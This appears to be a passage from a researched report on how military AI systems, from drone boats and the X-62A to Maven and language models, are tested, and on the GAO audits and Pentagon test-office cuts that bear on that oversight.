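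The United States is not party to the protocol, but its Directive 3000.09 calls for a preliminary legal review before an autonomous weapon enters formal development and a full one before fielding.

### China, Israel and Ukraine

China has rules for testing military equipment, but outsiders can see little of how it applies them to AI. Regulations that took effect in February 2022 provide for performance tests, operational tests and assessment in service, a sequence much like the American one. In international talks that year, China proposed banning only autonomous weapons that combine several extreme features, including being impossible to stop once activated and evolving without human control. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so the ban would not affect most real systems. As a party to Additional Protocol I, China must also conduct weapons reviews.

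Israel is not party to the protocol, though it says it reviews new weapons. Its military has stated that intelligence analysts must independently examine the targets its software suggests. That rule covers how analysts use the software and does not show how it was tested beforehand. Israel does not appear to have published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09.

Ukraine is party to the protocol, but it is also fighting for survival. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, it has shortened its approval procedures for drones and allowed military units to buy many of them directly. Manufacturers then get reports from the front within days. This gives Ukraine realistic evidence faster than most peacetime programmes can, although soldiers may suffer when the drones fail. Much less is public about what a drone with AI targeting must be shown to do before its first mission.

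### The UN decision of November 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they adopted 11 non-binding guiding principles, one of which recommends assessing and reducing risks during design, development, testing and deployment.

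On November 21, 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat reported that month that experts have two years to draft a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so either country could block a text.

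Even a binding text might include little about testing. Governments would have to agree on what to test without revealing their weapons' weaknesses, and outside inspectors could not easily check the results, since a software update can quickly change a weapon. Governments could more easily agree on a duty to test and keep records of the tests than on a common pass mark.

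## What audits and official inquiries found

GAO, the congressional auditor, published three audits between December 2025 and October 2026 that bear on whether Pentagon programmes follow testing rules and whether anyone checks. They cover ten of the Pentagon's AI projects, its test office and its testing policies. GAO's auditors read documents, analysed staffing data and questioned officials, so the audits can show whether the people and procedures for testing are in place, but not how often a particular model fails.

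### Ten AI projects

For its audit of October 14, 2026, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, and each answered questions about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents, according to GAO. Bot Mutiny's unsigned blog post *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten parts as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, two intelligence agencies and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction.

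GAO compared the projects with six "tenets" of responsible AI, which the Deputy Secretary of Defense set out in a 2021 memorandum. The tenets cover areas such as governance, requirements, the workforce and users' trust, and they encourage teams to verify systems and monitor them in use. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets are a memo, not a department instruction. She said people who build AI at the Pentagon still understood them to be important.

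Officials on six of the ten projects said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Looking for risks is part of testing, so this is less alarming than it sounds. The other four projects may have been harmless or very new, or their teams may not have looked for risks.

Four officials said that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets. Testers work from requirements, so if none requires a system to cope with unfamiliar conditions, it can pass all its tests without anyone trying it in such conditions.

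Seven of the ten officials said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. This may be the most worrying answer for learned software, because a team may not notice the effects of distribution shift without monitoring. But Czyz said some of the projects were at an early stage, when a team might reasonably not have planned its monitoring yet.

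The components did better on formal oversight. Nine of the ten had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

A project could follow the tenets, with an oversight board, trained staff and a monitoring plan, and still test its model on only a few hundred easy pictures. Excellent trials are also possible in a project that ignores the memorandum. None of the answers above includes an error rate or a number of trials.

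GAO's sample of ten projects cannot represent the 378 that officials had counted by February 2026, a total those officials told GAO was probably too low. GAO did not pick the ten at random and cautioned against generalising from them. Four of the ten lacked matching requirements. Even if the sample had been random, that result would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a share between about 12 and 74 percent of all projects.

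The answers are also somewhat old, and they come from people describing their own projects. According to EconoTimes, the survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025. It ended about five months before Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the January 2026 AI strategy, so it cannot show the strategy's effects. GAO did update its project descriptions to March 2026.

### Too few people to give advice

The Pentagon AI office has a Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for this work, including an AI ethicist, but the office had filled three by February 2026. Officials told GAO that the office was unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The restructuring followed the office's move in August 2025 from the Deputy Secretary's direct supervision to the research and engineering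 chief's.

The department leaves the testing of the 378 systems to the armed services and agencies. The division's three people supply guidance and expertise, which officials in GAO's survey said they wanted more of. A team that small could still write good guidance for everyone, but it could not help many of the project teams apply it.

The services also lost their main forum for sharing information. The Responsible AI Working Council, which has brought their officials together since 2021, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The AI office attributed the gap to other work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on managing AI risks. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they had during those months. The Air Force, for example, was setting up its own oversight and had trouble finding out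 what others did. The council now meets again, but it has no charter setting how often it should, and GAO warned that the meetings could lapse again.

In 2022 the Pentagon divided its plans for responsible AI into 64 tasks. According to its AI office's records, 29 of them were still unfinished in April 2026.

Bot Mutiny recounts two complaints from the survey that bear more directly on testing. The Marine Corps reported that the department's responsible-AI tools were not available on classified networks, and the Air Force said suppliers were not transparent about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models. Without information about the data, testers cannot be sure that a model was not trained on their test pictures.

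The Pentagon agreed to GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the division's staffing. It had done neither by October 22, but the audit had come out only a week earlier. It has been slow to act on older recommendations, however. GAO had earlier asked the AI office to set a timeline for working out who belongs to the department's AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed but wanted more money to do it fully, and GAO still listed the recommendation as open in September 2025.

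GAO found in a 2026 audit of several government agencies that the Pentagon also has no policy requiring officials to collect lessons from their AI purchases. Those lessons could include what testing requirements to put in a contract. One programme office may learn from experience that it needs the right to see a supplier's test data, and another may later sign a contract without that right.

The AI office has since become harder to follow from outside. The Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office after the president ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the office's redesigned website lists only its top two officials. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the programme for the Maven Smart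 System, software that helped to pick targets in Iran. The new name changes no rules, and the office says its programmes will continue uninterrupted. But a supplier, a member of Congress or a soldier with doubts about Maven's results would struggle to find out who is accountable for them.

### Cuts to the Pentagon test office

Staff at the Pentagon test office, called action officers, follow particular weapons programmes, review their test plans and judge whether the results are good enough. The office does not run most tests itself. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. The office had filled 106 of the 126 posts at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth also gave the office seven days to end its contractor support.

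GAO examined the effects between January and June 2026, using staffing data, documents and interviews. The table below follows the one in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), with totals added. It covers authorised civilian posts but not military staff.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
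| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total of the rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office regained half as many posts as remained after the cuts, and the cyber team is almost back to its old size. But the rows for May 2025 add up to only 89, so 37 of the 126 posts are unexplained.

Many of the 37 may have belonged to two directorates that the reorganisation abolished. One covered networks, space and missile defence, and the other strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Neither has a row in GAO's table. This is an inference from the numbers, and the table's treatment of the space and strategic warfare area makes it less certain. GAO describes that area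 as a product of the reorganisation, but the table gives it 14 posts for the month in which Hegseth ordered the changes, so at least some of the old posts must have been regrouped.

The second directorate matters most for AI. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research organisation that supports the test office under contract, has a group of projects with nearly the same name. IDA's *Strategic Initiatives, Policy, and Emerging Technologies* describes these projects as developing methods and guidance for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, among other things, and training testers to use them. If the directorate did similar work, Hegseth's order abolished the part of the office with the most expertise in testing AI and ended its main outside support in the same week. Some of that expertise may remain elsewhere in the office, which had already issued its manual on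 testing AI-enabled systems in December 2024.

The armed services had little expertise in testing AI. The 2023 National Academies study, which the Air Force requested, examined whether the service's test centre could test AI-enabled systems under realistic conditions. It described the Air Force as being in the early stages of using modern AI and recommended putting one general or senior civilian in charge of testing it.

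### What the smaller office can still oversee

The test office's oversight list had between 237 and 266 programmes in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2024. The number then fell by 35 percent, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025.

The drop somewhat overstates the loss of scrutiny. GAO found that the office removed some programmes because they had finished testing, merged with others or been cancelled, and these removals left no weapon unmonitored. It removed others because it decided that they no longer needed oversight, though an office with more staff might have decided differently. GAO's figures also cover weapons of every kind, so they do not show how many of the programmes involved AI.

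Even with the shorter list, the remaining staff have more to do. The office had about two listed programmes per authorised civilian post before the cuts and nearly four by January 2026. Action officers told GAO that they had to follow more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both, and named electronic warfare as one gap in expertise. An officer without that background may not notice that a test plan for an autonomous drone omits jamming, which is one of the first things an enemy is likely to try.

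The office oversees even less of the Pentagon's faster purchasing. By February 2026 it oversaw 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the "middle tier" route for prototypes and quickly fielded equipment. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Some action officers worried that the services could choose this route to avoid the operational and live-fire tests that the law requires of major programmes, though GAO did not report any programme that had done so.

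Two other losses are harder to count. The office's deputy directors used to hold a civilian rank roughly equal to a two-star general's, which helped when they told a general that a test was inadequate. More junior officials now do those jobs on top of their own. The end of contractor support also cut off access to IDA's central store of test data for about two months, just as action officers were taking over programmes from colleagues who had left.

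GAO concluded from these findings that soldiers are more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented" shortfalls. A unit that knows its drone works poorly at dusk can send someone to look instead, but if nobody has found and recorded that weakness, the unit learns about it in combat.

GAO found a raised risk that the office would miss something and a faulty weapon would reach troops, but no proven case of this happening. Such a case would be hard to find this soon, since weapons often take years to get from a test plan to a battle. Much of GAO's evidence on the effects comes from staff of the office that Hegseth cut, and they have reason to stress the harm. The staffing figures and the shorter list do not depend on their opinions.

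### The Pentagon's reasons for the cuts

Hegseth gave his reasons in a Department of Defense memorandum from 2025, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office. He argued that these functions slowed the delivery of the best systems to the armed forces, and expected the reorganization to save more than $300 million a year. A department statement, quoted in MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*, said the change would return the office to its legal role as an oversight body and show more trust in the services.

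This argument has some merit. Each service has its own test organisation, and a programme manager who must then satisfy a second office may spend months answering the same questions twice. GAO itself found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. An office that concentrates on the reviews required by law could also do them better than one with many other tasks.

However, whether work is "non-statutory" is a poor guide to whether it is redundant, especially for AI. Beyond its legal duties on major programmes, the office could largely decide how much effort to put into new test methods. Learned software needs such methods more than tanks do, because engineers already know how to test tanks. A cut that protects only the legal minimum will therefore tend to reduce work on new test methods.

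Hegseth gave a broader justification in November 2025, when he announced an overhaul of how the Pentagon buys weapons. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said, according to Military Times. In other words, the Pentagon should accept more failed purchases so that troops are less likely to go without equipment they need. This trade works if the failures are found while the equipment is still being bought. Independent testers help find them at that stage, so with fewer testers, some failures may go unnoticed until troops are using the equipment.

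The Pentagon has given Congress little evidence with which to judge the cuts to its test office. Congress told the office to report, within 60 days of the 2026 spending law, on how the reorganisation had affected its work. The office had not done so by May 2026 and was still analysing its workload in June, a year after the cuts. In August two Democratic members of the armed services committees, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, wrote to Hegseth to ask which studies had supported the decision and who had calculated the savings. Their letter, published by Warren's office (2026), also quotes the Pentagon's acknowledgement that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, took part in the internal review.

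Warren and Norcross oppose the cuts and call them "reckless", so their account is not neutral. Congress as a whole did not restore the posts, but its defence act of December 2025 requires the Secretary to request enough money each year for the test office to carry out its legal duties. GAO made no formal recommendations but raised questions for lawmakers, including whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee middle-tier programmes.

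### When testers arrive too late

In its third audit, published in December 2025, GAO criticised the Pentagon's testing from a different direction. The auditors compared the department's policies with the habits of companies that develop complicated products quickly, and they checked the paperwork of eight weapons programmes. They looked for four practices:

- involving testers in the first decisions about a programme
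- testing in repeated cycles while the design can still change
- giving testers the developer's digital twins and linked design records
- asking users for their opinions throughout

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that these practices were largely missing from the policies for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most of the Pentagon's weapons spending. The policies for software and urgent needs were closer to them. This is fairly good news for AI, since most new military software can take the software route. But the audit measured whether policies would help programmes learn quickly, not how hard the tests were. It also covered only binding policies, leaving out the optional guidance that contains much of the department's advice on AI.

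The audit gives reason to doubt that testing itself delays new weapons. Programmes often blame delays on problems discovered in tests, and the 79 major programmes that GAO reviewed in 2025 expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years in 2019. GAO attributes the delays to unrealistic promises made at the start of many programmes, which first become apparent in testing. The same faults would cost far less to fix if testers found them in the second year rather than the tenth. Skipping the tests would avoid the delay but leave the faults in place.

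Testers who are involved early in developing a model that recognises targets could help choose the training data and set aside test pictures before the developer has seen them. They could also ask for pictures taken in snow, rather than only reporting at the end that the model fails in those conditions.

GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that the Pentagon had not yet addressed any of the 13.

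Hegseth's overhaul of November 2025 agrees with GAO's advice in calling for modern test facilities and a more adaptable approach to testing, but departs from it in calling for less oversight of tests and fewer requirements. GAO had finished its analysis by then and did not assess the changes. The companies GAO studied move fast because they test early and often, so an armed service that dropped tests without adding earlier ones would be following only part of their approach.

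### The end of public test reports

For many years, the test office's annual reports were the public's main source of independent judgements on whether American weapons work. By July 31, 2026, the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. A month later, in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, Terrill (2026) described the removal as an end to public reporting.

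Warren and Norcross argue that the removal defeats the intent of Congress. They cite a law that requires the office, when it classifies a report or restricts its circulation, to give Congress an unrestricted version at the same time. But the passage they quote is about what the office submits to Congress and does not mention a website. The office could perhaps comply while making the reports much harder for everyone else to find, and a member of Congress would then have to release the unrestricted version for the public to see it.

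A government has good reasons to keep some test results secret. An enemy who reads that a target-recognition model misses trucks under a certain kind of netting will buy the netting, and the developer may need months to collect pictures and retrain the model. The case for secrecy is weaker for the reports that the office took down, because officials had already cleared them for release without the classified details. Removing them also does little to hide old findings, since an enemy has had years to download copies. Ceasing to publish new reports would be a greater change.

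The reports covered the general state of testing as well as individual weapons. In its fiscal 2025 report, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, called for more open-air range space and better links between ranges, so that testers could assess unmanned systems and other new weapons working together. The current ranges limit how realistically anyone can test a group of autonomous drones, and disclosing this does not reveal how to defeat the drones. Without such reports, outsiders depend more on audits like GAO's, which take months or years to complete, and on whatever results the services and manufacturers choose to release.

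## Published test results for particular military AI systems

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, sent its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) to Congress in March 2026. The report covers American weapons of every kind for the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2025. The office has since removed its links to its annual reports, but POGO, a Washington watchdog group, archived copies.

### What the Pentagon test office reported

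The office's oversight list covers 173 systems but does not mark which of them use AI. At least six are uncrewed aircraft or vessels: the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the Navy's MQ-25 tanker and MQ-4C patrol aircraft, two kinds of drone boat and a very large underwater drone. Of these, only the MQ-25 and MQ-4C have their own chapters in the report. The Army's TITAN, a ground station that helps find targets for long-range weapons, is also on the list without a chapter, although the office approved its test strategy during the year. A missing chapter may mean only that operational testing has not started.

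Across 26 evaluations of all kinds of equipment, the office judged the testing adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Its reasons for low grades included a lack of operational testing before early fielding, and tests of a version that differed from the one in the field. It found 4 of 11 systems (36 percent) operationally effective, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years, but 11 systems are too few to establish a decline.

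These totals do not separate AI from other equipment. The grade "effective" also applies to a whole system's performance in its missions, so it does not show how many false alarms a target-recognition model raises or how the model performs outside the conditions it was designed for.

One chapter covers the Army's Air Launched Effects, small drones that a helicopter releases to find enemy air defences or act as decoys. The Army wants groups of these drones to reassign tasks among themselves, without an operator's help, whenever the group loses or gains a drone. It cancelled an operational demonstration planned for the summer of 2024 because the technology was immature. That September the vendor led a flight test in which the drone launched from a helicopter, accepted new instructions and landed itself. DOT&E considered the programme too immature for even a preliminary assessment.

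In July 2025 the Army moved the programme to the acquisition route for urgent needs, and the independent test office stopped overseeing it without ever having been able to assess the autonomous drones. The Army may still test them thoroughly, and its new plan to issue, improve and reissue them could expose faults quickly.

In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, DOT&E says it needs simulated ranges for testing autonomous systems, and staff who can analyse enough data to quantify the performance and risk of AI. It considers AI models too complex to test adequately in dedicated operational tests alone, and also wants to use data from a system's whole life.

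Some work on test methods is under way. The office's threat-intelligence group studied 38 projects that use AI in electronic warfare, such as jamming, and wrote 19 reports on topics that included test design and performance measures. It gave the collected reports to testers and intelligence agencies. In March 2025, the office also sent the Senate Armed Services Committee a report on testing whether AI systems can survive attack.

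### The X-62A, a fighter flown by AI

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 fighter that can imitate the handling of other aircraft, and its flights are among the best-documented trials of any military AI. The flights followed a 2020 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which an AI pilot beat a human F-16 pilot in all five rounds of a simulated dogfight. DARPA and the Air Force then set out to repeat the contest with real aircraft.

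The AI agents learned from millions of data points in a simulator before they flew, according to Fortune (2024). Engineers fed the results of each flight back into the simulator to train the agents further. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, engineers could also swap the agents on board within minutes, so pilots sometimes completed tests for two research programmes within hours of each other.

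An AI-controlled aircraft flew its first dogfight against a crewed F-16 in September 2023, less than a year after engineers first installed AI agents in it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose engagements in which the aircraft came within about 2,000 feet of each other.

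The team could change the AI so quickly because it kept the protections around it the same. A safety pilot is always aboard, according to FlightGlobal, and automatic "safety trips" disconnect the AI if the aircraft exceeds set limits. Bill Gray, one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that the team kept the trips unchanged while letting "completely unproven robots" fly the aircraft. He said every test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally. Engineers propose a similar arrangement for machine learning in airliners.

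The safety pilots did not have to intervene in the dogfights. That is encouraging, but 21 flights are a small sample. Even if there had been no interventions on any of the 21, that would show with 95 percent confidence only that a safety pilot would need to intervene on fewer than about 13 percent of flights. The calculation also assumes that the software stayed the same, but it changed during the testing.

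DARPA kept the dogfight scores secret, so the public knows that the AI flew safely with a pilot ready to take over, but not how often it won. The aircraft made about two dozen similar flights between the first dogfight and May 2024. Later, the Air Force Test Center installed an AI agent from an outside supplier and tested stronger rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users.

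The X-62A's operators told Fortune that no other country had an AI jet like it, and the magazine found no indication that China had tested such AI outside a simulator. But China publishes much less about its military aircraft than the United States does, so outsiders would not be able to tell if it had a secret flight-test programme.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force intends its Collaborative Combat Aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters and carry out parts of a mission on their own. General Atomics' prototype, the YFQ-42A, first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A, also called Fury, followed in October. Fiscal 2025 ended between the two flights, which is probably why the test office listed the programme but wrote no chapter on it.

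A first flight shows that an aircraft's airframe, engine and flight controls work together, but it is little evidence of whether the software will make good decisions in a fight. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* cites a Wall Street Journal report that in August 2025 a mechanical problem damaged a Fury's engine before a planned test flight. The damage delayed tests of the aircraft's AI but gave no evidence of how well the AI works.

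Test teams can copy much of the X-62A's approach, including its gradual build-up and its use of flight data to correct the simulator. The X-62A had a safety pilot, but the new aircraft have no cockpit, so the teams have to rely on empty airspace, commands from the ground and automatic limits. The most informative results would be the number of flights on which AI controlled the mission, how often a person had to step in, and whether the software changed between those flights.

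### The Navy's drone boats

In July 2025 the Navy tested its leading drone boats off California, in an event meant to showcase them. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another boat hit it on the starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, made the two boats, and Reuters obtained videos of the collision.

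A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain was rescued from the water and declined medical attention. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another supplier.

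That cause matters for testing because each company could have tested its own part thoroughly and still missed a fault that appeared only when the parts worked together. Directive 3000.09 requires testers to look for this kind of unexpected behaviour. A joint trial is the right place to find it, provided that everyone is kept at a safe distance.

An earlier failure occurred in May, when more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice, Anduril's command software, stopped automatically because they had not followed their instructions, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Daily Upside. Anduril described what appears to be the same event, saying that several boats had to be towed to shore because of a software fault, which engineers fixed before testing resumed. Stopping is often a sensible response to a fault, but it is less safe when nearby boats may not avoid the stopped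 one, as the July collision showed.

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, a supplier of autonomy software. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety and capability of its product. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents.

By then the Navy had already committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month. Starting production this early may be sensible for cheap boats if software updates can fix their faults, and a large fleet gives testers more boats to experiment with. But faults in the hull or engine would be expensive to correct once hundreds of boats existed.

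The press accounts do not include the number of test runs or hours at sea, so a reader cannot calculate how often the boats fail. They might have failed on three runs out of 30 or out of 3,000. Crash reports from driverless-car companies are hard to interpret without the miles driven for the same reason.

### Anduril's crashes and its reply

Anduril, a Californian company, makes drones, uncrewed jets and the software that links them. During a demonstration over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in November 2025, an Air Force plane released an Anduril Altius drone, which dived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiralled to earth in a separate test. Reuters reported both crashes in *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, citing an Air Force test summary. On the day of the demonstration, the Pentagon announced it would buy up to $50 million more of the drones,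 partly for testing and training.

An Anduril spokesperson called the reported failures "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and said that the company deliberately pushes its systems to their limits. She said that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours in tests, demonstrations and deployments, but she did not give the results. Reuters could not determine how many flights had failed.

Anduril gave a longer defence in a blog post, which Chomsky summarised in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. "We do fail … a lot," the company wrote. It said more than 200 engineers carry out thousands of tests a year at six sites. In one Altius trial, checks at a separate site found that a software problem made the launch tube recoil dangerously. The team stopped, fixed the problem and flew successfully two days later. Anduril also said that early security reviews of an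 Army command system found weaknesses, which engineers corrected within weeks. In *Anduril CEO*, Albergotti (2025) reported that Brian Schimpf, the company's chief executive, blamed established competitors for the bad publicity and accused them of "fighting dirty".

Anduril is right that failures during development are normal. A company that never fails a test may be choosing easy ones, and developmental testing is meant to lead to fixes like those Anduril describes. But Anduril had described Altius as ready for battle and had already delivered the drones to Ukraine and Taiwan. A crash is more worrying in a product that soldiers already use than in an early prototype, unless the test involved a new version or conditions beyond the product's stated limits.

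More figures are available for Ghost X, a small reconnaissance helicopter. One spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during a US Army exercise in Germany in January 2025. Anduril traced the fault to a rotor and fixed it. The company said one Army brigade then flew the drone for more than 200 hours on nearly 400 sorties and "performed 300 percent more effectively" than units without it. Chomsky's account does not explain how effectiveness was measured. An Army spokesperson praised the drone's performance in cold, hot and high places but said units wanted better power management in extreme cold.

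Of Anduril's reported setbacks, the stopped boats are the most informative about autonomy software. The problems with the Fury engine and the Ghost X rotor were mechanical faults, not failures of AI. Public accounts do not explain why two Altius drones crashed at Eglin, or why an interceptor drone crashed in Oregon in August 2025 and started a 22-acre fire.

### The Drone Dominance fly-offs

The Drone Dominance programme grew out of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), a July 2025 memorandum in which Secretary Pete Hegseth called for small drones to spread rapidly through every unit. The memorandum let commanders with the rank of colonel or Navy captain grant authority to operate. Hegseth also called for a buying strategy that would help front-line troops modify drones within 24 hours.

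The Pentagon chooses drone suppliers through competitive fly-offs. It invited 25 companies to the first fly-off, at Fort Benning in Georgia in February 2026, where military operators flew the companies' drones. It planned to spend about $1 billion over four rounds, buying more drones from fewer companies each time.

The strengths of this design are that ordinary users fly the drones, rival products attempt the same tasks, and a company can lose an order if its drone performs badly. The Pentagon places large orders in many weapons programmes without such a direct comparison. Companies can also correct faults and return for later rounds.

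Ranking drones, however, does not measure their reliability, because the best of 25 could still fail often. A score for hitting targets also reflects the pilot's skill as well as the drone's performance. Many cheap attack drones are steered by a person watching video, so their success is not evidence about autonomous target selection. And if troops change a drone's software or radio the day before a mission, the drone they fly is not quite the one that competed.

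### Maven's accuracy

In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. In snow, Maven's accuracy could fall below 30 percent. A targeting officer said they could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it.

The figures support the case for testing outside normal conditions. In snow, the software might find only half as many tanks as a commander who knew only the 60 percent figure would expect. The figures don't include the size of the test or the number of false alarms. If the software often labels buses as tanks, an officer who approves 80 targets an hour has 45 seconds per target to notice a mistake.

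The 2024 results are not a reliable measure of Maven's current accuracy, because developers have had almost three years to retrain its models. Current versions could be far more accurate, though accuracy could also be lower in a new region or on a new kind of target.

In a 2021 Air Force experiment, a target-recognition program was right about 25 percent of the time after testers changed the viewing angle and the number of missiles in the scene, a general told reporters, according to Defense One. The program's confidence was about 90 percent. An operator who relied on that score would have had no warning that the software was working in conditions it could not handle reliably.

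Maven was not on the Pentagon test office's oversight list in September 2025, although it had been in use for years and would help select targets in Iran within months. There was therefore no reason to expect the office to publish an independent assessment of it. Other testers, such as the intelligence agency that runs part of the programme and the units that use the software, can still evaluate it.

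### Language models

Developers of commercial language models usually publish more test results than weapons makers do. Their "system cards", long reports that accompany new models, typically include scores on coding and science questions, and the results of attempts to make the model misbehave and of tests of whether it could help someone build a weapon. The Pentagon can use these results instead of repeating all the work, but the tests rarely cover tasks such as comparing two plans of attack or summarising contradictory intelligence reports.

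The military version of a model may also behave differently from the public one. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, and said that they refuse less often when working with classified information. The company said the models had gone through the same safety testing as its others. But a public model's refusal score would be a poor guide to how often Claude Gov refuses, because Anthropic deliberately changed that behavior.

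In January 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced the results of a red-teaming exercise it ran with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit organisation. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on summarising medical notes and answering questions as a medical adviser. The participants recorded more than 800 possible weaknesses and biases.

That exercise was valuable because the testers were experts in the work and examined particular tasks rather than whether a model was good in general. But its 800 findings do not establish an error rate, and medical results cannot show how a model would perform in a military headquarters.

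The AI office had also hired Scale AI in February 2024 to develop ways of testing language models for military work. The project was to include test sets for tasks such as organising the findings of after-action reports, which record what went well or badly in an operation. The office has good reason to keep the test questions private, but it could still publish how many it asked and how often each model answered correctly, figures that ChatGPT's security approval does not provide.

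### Why crashes are easier to count than wrong answers

The published results differ in what they would need before anyone could calculate a failure rate.

| Case | Amount of testing reported | Result reported | Main missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A | 21 flights, with software changes | No intervention in the dogfights | Dogfight scores and results for one fixed version |
| Navy drone boats | No number of runs or hours | A collision, a capsized support boat and a group of stopped boats | Successful runs |
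| Altius | More than 2,000 flight hours, according to Anduril | Two crashes in November 2025 | Total failures and their causes |
| Maven in 2024 | No number of images | About 60 percent of tanks identified, below 30 percent in snow | False alarms |
| Medical language models | More than 200 testers | More than 800 possible weaknesses | Number of attempts |

The X-62A has the clearest published test record partly because it is a research aircraft. Its sponsors wanted to show that AI could fly safely, which they could do without revealing how an operational weapon would behave in combat. They also had established flight-test methods to follow. Those preparing a system for war have more to keep secret, so published results probably make the difference in testing look larger than it is.

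Physical failures are also harder to conceal. A crashed drone leaves wreckage, and soldiers may film it. When targeting software misses a tank in a photograph, the error may remain unknown unless someone later checks the picture. Journalists therefore probably learn about a larger share of crashes than of wrong recommendations, even if the wrong recommendations do more harm.

A lack of published results does not prove that a system went untested. The Pentagon may have detailed results for Maven and for language models on classified networks, and it has good reason to keep some of them secret. But a programme could disclose how many trials it ran, whether it fielded the version it tested and whether independent testers saw the results, without revealing to an enemy which camouflage works.

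## What laboratory experiments show about failures under stress

Researchers outside weapons programmes mostly use publicly available models and data, so they can publish figures that military programmes often keep secret, such as the number of trials and the error rate before and after a change in conditions. Their experiments can prove that a failure is possible and measure how often it happens in one set of conditions, but they cannot show how often soldiers would meet those conditions. The experiments also seldom test the models used in the field.

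### New terrain, angles and sensors

Radar can find vehicles through cloud and at night. For more than 25 years, researchers have used MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, to measure how well software recognises them. The best networks now score about 99 percent. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the vehicle in every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground, and then trained and tested a network on what remained. The network still identified the vehicle type correctly 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

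The network could do this because the ground differed slightly between vehicle types, and the same patches appeared in the training and test images. All the MSTAR images come from flat grassland, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (2025). That paper introduced a larger collection showing 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene.

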